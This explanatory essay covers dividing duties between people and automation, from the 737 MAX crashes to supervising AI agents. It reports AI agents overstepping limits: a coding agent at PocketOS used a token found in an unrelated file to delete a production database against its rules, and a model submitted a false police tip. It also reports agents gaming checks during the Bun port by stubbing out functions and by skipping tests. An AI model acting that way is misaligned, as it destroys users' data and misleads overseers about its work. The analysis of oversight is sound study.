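Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The table is based on the timeline in the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The *stick shaker* vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

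| Minutes and seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The captain's stick shaker starts and continues for most of the flight |
| 0:09 | The first officer reports that the airspeed readings disagree |
| 0:37 | He reports that the altitude readings disagree |
| 1:02 | The captain asks for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed |
| 1:58 | The flaps finish retracting, and the stabiliser pushes the nose down for about 10 seconds |
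| 4:42 | The first officer starts reading the unreliable-airspeed checklist |
| 4:52 | With the flaps up again, MCAS begins a long series of activations |
| 10:13 | The captain asks the first officer to take over the flying |
| 11:19 | The flight recorder stops |

The crew received several alerts pointing to faulty instruments before MCAS activated. Choosing the airspeed checklist was reasonable, but following it kept the first officer busy while the captain countered the stabiliser's movements. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous runaway, but MCAS stopped whenever the captain used his trim switches and then started again.

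The captain countered MCAS's nose-down commands more than 20 times. KNKT's account of the handover records only his request that the first officer take control and the reply "I have control", with no explanation of how much correction the plane needed. In the last minute, MCAS pushed the nose down for more than 20 seconds in total, while the first officer used the trim switches to raise it for about ten seconds. All 189 people on board died.

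Nine days later, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had better instructions when the same kind of fault occurred on 10 March 2019. They discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before the crash, the electric controls moved the stabiliser again, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS activated five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

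The Lion Air captain first used his switches about 11 seconds after the stabiliser began to move, and the Ethiopian captain after about 12. Both may have pulled on the column sooner, but neither followed the complete procedure at the first activation, as Boeing had assumed pilots would. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses, and compared the problem with the confusing messages on Air France 447.

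KNKT reached a similar conclusion about the assumptions and also listed other contributing factors, nine in all. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) summarises KNKT as finding that Boeing started the chain of events, but that there would have been no crash without the other factors.

### Changes to the aircraft and its certification

The second crash led to a 20-month worldwide grounding, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle rises too far. It also limited the software so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Pilots now train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.

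The first change matters most for the division of work because pilots no longer have to diagnose an MCAS fault when the sensors disagree. The other changes make their remaining duty easier.

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said that when manufacturers assume pilots will respond to a fault quickly and correctly, the FAA should require them to consider every alert that could accompany the fault. It also said the FAA should develop validated ways to test such assumptions and require aircraft systems that show pilots which action to take first. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew.

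### Individual failure or a duty people could not reliably meet

The case against Vasquez is strong. She knew the rule about phones, and watching television is more than the lapse in concentration that anyone might have after an hour of monitoring. The NTSB thought she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been paying attention.

The case for blaming the arrangement rests partly on the NTSB's own view that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Uber gave her no partner, hardly checked on her and designed a system that gave her no warning in the second when it most depended on her. Eighteen other operators had broken the phone rule, which suggests that the problem went beyond one careless employee.

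Herzberg would probably have lived if either the operator, Vasquez, had been paying attention or Volvo's braking had been switched on. Vasquez was therefore responsible for breaking the rule, and Uber for making a person's attention the only remaining protection. Punishing the operator does not fix that reliance on attention, since even an operator who never touches a phone will sometimes miss a rare failure.

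The pilots, by contrast, were trying to do their job, but some investigators still consider their performance important. The US and French agencies published separate comments on Ethiopia's final report in 2022, and the NTSB (2022) said the Ethiopian investigators had failed to include its comments. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played a greater role than the design.

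On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, different pilots had the same fault and landed safely. They did not respond as Boeing assumed either, since MCAS activated several times before the captain used the cutout switches. A third pilot in the cockpit also helped by warning them that the plane was diving. The flight is the best evidence that a crew could perform the duty, but a safety assessment needs evidence that ordinary crews will nearly always manage it.

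AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* notes that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the agency's 2019 report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, so its findings do not settle how well they performed. A designer can learn from the pilots' difficulties without deciding that they made no mistakes.

### Hindsight bias

Anyone reading about these accidents already knows how they end, which can lead to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. This bias can make a person's choices look careless even if they were sensible given what she knew at the time.

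Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the Tempe crash was "predictable and avoidable". But Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, and a manager could have taken this as evidence that one operator was enough.

One way to limit the bias is to rely on what people had written down before the accident. By this standard, Landsberg has a good case against Uber, which had trained operators to expect jaywalkers and had caught some operators using phones. Boeing could also have worked out in advance which alerts a faulty sensor would cause. But the Lion Air pilots could not have looked up the software, because their manuals left it out.

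Timelines can make hindsight bias worse because they include mainly the events that turned out to matter. Air traffic controllers gave the Lion Air crew eight new headings during the emergency, and the first officer had to answer them while he found and read a checklist. An investigator can compensate by replaying everything the crew saw and heard to pilots who do not know the outcome. Some of the replays should end harmlessly, so that the pilots cannot assume every alert leads to a disaster.

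### What accident records leave out

Even a fair investigation cannot show how often unclear duties cause harm. Suppose investigators find an unclear duty in eight out of ten accidents. Operators with unclear duties may have had to step in 8,000 times and those with clear duties only 2,000 times, in which case both groups had one accident per 1,000 interventions. To tell whether clarity helps, researchers also need to count the interventions that worked.

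People seldom record near misses fully. After the flight before the Lion Air 610 crash, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but not the stick shaker, the runaway stabiliser or his use of the cutout switches. Someone returned the switches to normal after landing. The engineers therefore looked for an instrument fault, and the next crew took over a plane whose most dangerous problem was missing from its log. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, thought that the captain had not fully understood how the symptoms were connected.

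Boeing's records listed only 30 flights with stick-shaker warnings between 2001 and 2018, including this one. The flight might never have been listed if the plane had not crashed the next day.

Accident records leave out the crews who coped with an unclear duty, which can make the danger look greater or smaller than it is. Hundreds of crews may have coped easily, or hundreds may have only just managed. An accident can still disprove the assumption that pilots will always respond in time, and can show how the response failed, but it cannot provide the failure rate.

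Companies could collect better evidence from routine operation. When an Uber operator took control of the car, a tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for other takeovers. Counting those choices and checking them against the video would have shown how often operators got the car out of danger. California requires companies to report how often their test systems disengage, but the NTSB cites Koopman and Osyk's warning that a company could lower its total by leaving the system engaged in riskier situations.

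The waterworks has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its operator already logs the reason for each takeover, and she could add which alerts she received, what she first thought was wrong and how long she took to respond. Her manager should not treat a low number of takeovers as a sign of good work, because that would give her a reason to take over too late or leave takeovers out of the log.

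## Dividing work with AI agents

Engineers defined in advance the job that the software in the Uber car and the 737 MAX did. An *AI agent*'s job is defined much more loosely. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses the steps itself. While a chatbot only answers questions, an agent can run commands on a computer, edit files, send emails and fill in forms on websites.

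Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can write down every sequence of actions an agent might take, because developers build agents to be flexible. This makes the operator's duties harder to list, since the procedure for listing them starts with the functions that the machine performs.

Companies can be as vague as the law about what a "human in the loop" does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, lists seven possible meanings, from setting the goal to investigating an incident afterwards. Someone who agrees to take the role therefore has reason to ask which of these duties it includes.

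### Four duties around an agent

Suppose the waterworks gives an agent the job of maintaining its pumps. The agent reads the maintenance records, orders parts, books contractors and writes to residents about interruptions. The operator could have one or more of four duties.

| Duty | What she must know | Time it takes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What the action will do and why the agent needs it | Seconds or minutes per action, all day | She approves out of habit |
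| Reviewing finished work | What a good result looks like, and what the agent may have damaged on the way | More as the agent produces more | The work looks right but isn't, or the harm is already done |
| Setting limits in advance | What the agent can reach and the worst it could do there | Hours at the start, then regular updates | A limit is missing, too loose or only an instruction |
| Handling exceptions | What the agent was doing and why it stopped | Little on most days, a lot on bad ones | The agent does not detect the problem, or nobody answers |

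A single request can be hard to judge, even though approving each action sounds the safest. If the agent asks to buy a pump seal for $180, the operator has to know which pump needs it, whether the storeroom has one, and whether the agent ordered the same seal last week. The agent also has to ask before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking after an irreversible act as "notification rather than control".

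Reviewing finished work lets her see related actions together. She would spot two orders for the same seal more easily in a weekly list than in two requests four days apart, and she could still return the extra seal. But review after the fact comes too late for actions she can't undo, such as an email telling 3,000 residents to boil their water.

Reviewers also take shortcuts to cope with the work of overseeing agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Mitchell et al., 2026) describes two that software developers use: assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

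Once limits are in place, they work without anyone watching. The waterworks could give the agent an account that cannot spend more than $500 on an order and has no connection to the chlorine pump. A written instruction not to spend more than $500 is weaker, because the agent can still spend more. In either case, the operator has to anticipate what could go wrong.

On an ordinary day, she spends the least time on handling exceptions, but she starts each one without knowing what the agent has been doing. She also depends on the agent to stop and ask her, much as pilots depend on automation to signal that it has reached its limits.

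### Three hours or twenty minutes

Suppose the operator has to approve everything, and the agent sends 240 requests in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. The approvals take three hours if she spends 45 seconds on each, but only 20 minutes if she spends five seconds.

She needs 45 seconds to open an order and compare it with the stock list, but only five to read the request and click. For 240 approvals a day, that is three hours or 20 minutes. The log will look the same either way, so a manager who looks only at the log may conclude that 20 minutes is enough. Neither total includes the time she needs to get back to her own work after each interruption.

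If she can spare only one hour a day, she can check 80 requests properly, and someone has to find a safe way to remove the other 160. Otherwise she will probably click through all 240 too quickly to check each one properly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

### What users approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

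Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the 97% does not prove that people click without reading. An experiment commissioned by Anthropic is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

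The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. The drop after 50 requests fits approval fatigue, though some of it could be because testers who click quickly also get through more requests. Even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would miss more than half.

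Many users have stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched off approval checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval. For those commands, the users' duty had changed from approving each one to setting limits in advance, but many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

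Experience seems to push people the same way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so more often but did not interrupt the agent much more often. Anthropic partly attributes the change to growing trust. In the study itself, which The Greek Courier reproduces as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic adds that some users may simply be changing a default setting they never wanted.

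### How much time supervising AI takes

The main figures for office work in general come from a survey by the Work AI Institute of Glean, a company that sells AI software to businesses, with university researchers. It covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia between December 2025 and January 2026. The workers spent an average of 6.4 hours a week "botsitting", according to Eberly in *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired*. People Matters says this includes giving AI tools context, reviewing their answers and correcting errors.

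Workers spent 37% of their AI time supervising and correcting output, 36% producing work with AI, and most of the rest learning the tools. Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports that they also estimated AI saved them about 11 hours a week. If that estimate doesn't subtract the time spent supervising and correcting output, the net saving is under five hours.

These are workers' own estimates, and people often misjudge how they spend their time. If the 37% and the 6.4 hours describe the same work, the average worker spends about 17 hours a week on AI, which seems high. The survey also covers AI tools in general, so it does not show how long people spend overseeing agents. Still, 6.4 hours a week is a lot of work to leave out of a job description. While 75% of workers said AI made them more productive, only 13% said their organisation was performing significantly better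 because of it.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on oversight

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents weaken the very oversight that their developers rely on to make them safe. The argument has four steps:

1. *The user has two jobs.* She is trying to get her own work done with the agent, and she is also supposed to judge whether each action is safe.
2. *The agent produces more than she can follow.* Its plans, reasoning and actions arrive faster than she can read them, and what she needs to know may be spread across several programs.
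3. *She gets worse at checking.* While the agent does the work, she loses track of it and practises less, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.
4. *Her approvals may shape the next agent.* Developers often evaluate agents by whether users approve of the results, and may train them on the same signals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce more of it.

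They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence for the first two steps is fairly strong, and the 97% approval rate is consistent with them. For the third step, Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention declines during a session, but a lasting loss of skill is less certain because Shen and Tamkin tested only programmers who were learning something new.

The fourth step is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop and do not show that any company's training has produced it. It is plausible because developers could cause it without bad intentions, just by treating an approval as evidence that someone examined the action and found it correct, when that person may have clicked without checking.

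Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. Anthropic's figures suggest that many users do adapt, but by switching off these checks.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not that they would solve the problem, because a tired person may not read an explanation and a wrong one can mislead her. They also consider it undemonstrated that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, and note that regulations require oversight now. They add that those rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone realistically can, a criticism that applies to Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

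They also propose changes to how employers manage the work. Employers could rotate people between tasks, stop rewarding them for how much they approve, and ensure that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it. Employers could also plant known errors and give people who miss them a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees instead of improving the job.

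### Fewer, better-chosen approvals

Several of the proposals would give the operator fewer decisions to make. Written rules could define what the agent may do without approval. The agent could complete a unit of work and then present all the changes together. It could stop for explicit approval only before a consequential step. The operator could also record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that she doesn't just agree with it.

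Anthropic has gone further and used a program to do the approving. Since August 2026, most new Claude Code sessions outside large companies have started in *auto mode*, where a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. When an action is blocked, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

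The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%.

| | Testers refused | Testers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the same testers had also checked everything the classifier allowed, they would have caught only six more commands. A company that kept both checks would pay people to approve thousands of safe actions for very little extra protection.

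Anthropic benefits commercially if users accept this result, since auto mode lets its agents work longer without stopping. Some of its other evidence is weaker than the experiment. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model judged the harm.

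The experiment shows that a program can outperform people who check everything. It did not test Mitchell and colleagues' preferred arrangement, in which a person examines a few important actions with time to think. The nearest evidence that people engage more with such decisions is that users rejected 39% of plans, though a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach rather than because it is unsafe.

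The waterworks operator would still do better to choose which requests she reviews. If an automatic check and a spending limit dealt with 228 of the 240 daily requests, she could spend five minutes on each of the remaining 12, or an hour in total. Those 12 should be requests for actions that she could not undo, that affect people outside the waterworks, or that would cost more to repair than to check, as in the cost-of-checking formula. She should also review a random sample of the other 228, because otherwise nobody would learn what the automatic check was missing.

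Some programmers already divide their work roughly like this. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary, but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

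In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and estimates that translating it would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. With up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, the translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

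Sumner could not have approved each action or read all the results. The change added just over a million lines, which would take 280 hours to read at one line a second, longer than the whole project. He put his effort into preparation instead. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, had Claude analyse how the program managed memory, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

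For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Bun's existing tests then made over a million individual checks of the program's behaviour.

Sumner watched the process and changed it when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began interfering with each other's files, so he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, the copies got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

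Sumner was therefore responsible for noticing failures, but he had made this possible by dividing the duty. The reviewers looked for bad code, the tests checked for bad behaviour, and he watched for signs that the process itself was failing. Before accepting the result, he also confirmed that the tests were running, since an agent can make a test suite pass by skipping tests.

Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced and the system still missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one check also added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the released version, so the file was added in the developers' version but not in the released one. The team did not release the translation as a new numbered version as soon as it was accepted, which gave them more time to find such faults.

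Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this account is not independent. The task was also unusually suitable for agents, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests existed before the agents started. An agent that writes to residents about water interruptions has nothing comparable to check its work against.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes the incident from the founder's point of view.

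The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it found login details that did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. The agent then deleted the volume, which held live customer data and its backups, in nine seconds.

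PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless someone asked for them. But the token allowed the deletion, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing".

He also published the agent's account of the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's explanation may not reflect what drove its actions, so the account is a poor guide to the cause, much worse than the token's permissions.

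Crane noticed the loss quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but by then he could not undo it. Someone needed to notice beforehand that a token created for managing web addresses could also delete data. Crane blames Railway, which he says offered no way to restrict a token and gave no warning. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process did not make it obvious which to choose.

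PocketOS had a duty to know what its agent could reach, and it had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. But Railway was better placed to see the danger, because it knew what the token allowed and that deletions through its website could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions by a program took effect immediately. Neither company seems to have considered itself responsible for checking the combined risk of a powerful token and immediate deletion.

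Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to the customer. A confirmation could stop a deletion before it began, but it adds another request that a tired person may approve. The delay gives that person time to discover the mistake from its effects, which took minutes at PocketOS.

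### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case, though it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on random web pages.

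The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Two days later, Anthropic described such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and said those it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

Sumner was watching his agents, and Crane's customers could not work without their data. Here, no user was waiting for a result, and the police had no reason to investigate a harmless-looking entry in a spam folder. The spam filter kept the tip from investigators, but it did not alert anyone that an AI company's test was filling in police forms.

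Anthropic therefore had the duty to notice, because it had started the test, knew that the pages were real and could have kept a record of everything the model submitted. The police should not have to read their spam to find out about another organisation's experiments.

Having a person approve each action would have been a poor remedy, since someone clicking through hundreds of invented tasks might well have approved this one. Fortune reports that Anthropic is modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. Blocking the model from submitting any form on a site that Anthropic does not control would be a firmer limit. If a test needed to submit such forms, a named employee could read the list of submissions at the end of each day, while there was still time to phone the police and withdraw a false tip.
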